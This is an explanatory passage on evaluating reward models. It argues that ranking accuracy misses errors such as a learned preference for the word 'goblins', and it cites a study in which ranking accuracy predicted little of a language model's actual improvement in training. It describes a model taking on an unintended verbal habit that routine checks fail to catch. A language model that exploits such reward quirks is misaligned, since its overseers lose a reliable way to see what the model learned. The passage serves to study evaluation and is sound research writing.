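These categories concern the true reward, so an error that only favours one of several equally good answers counts as harmless, even though it can create a verbal habit. The usual check on a reward model, ranking accuracy, would miss it too. Ranking accuracy measures how often the model scores a better answer above a worse one, so a preference for goblins among equally good answers does not lower it. It is also a weak guide to how much a language model improves in training. Shang and colleagues trained four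 language models with each of 13 reward models, using a further reward model to stand in for the true reward. Even after they adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore harmless errors, its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. A paired audit would detect a preference for goblins only if someone thought to look for the word, as OpenAI's safety researcher had.
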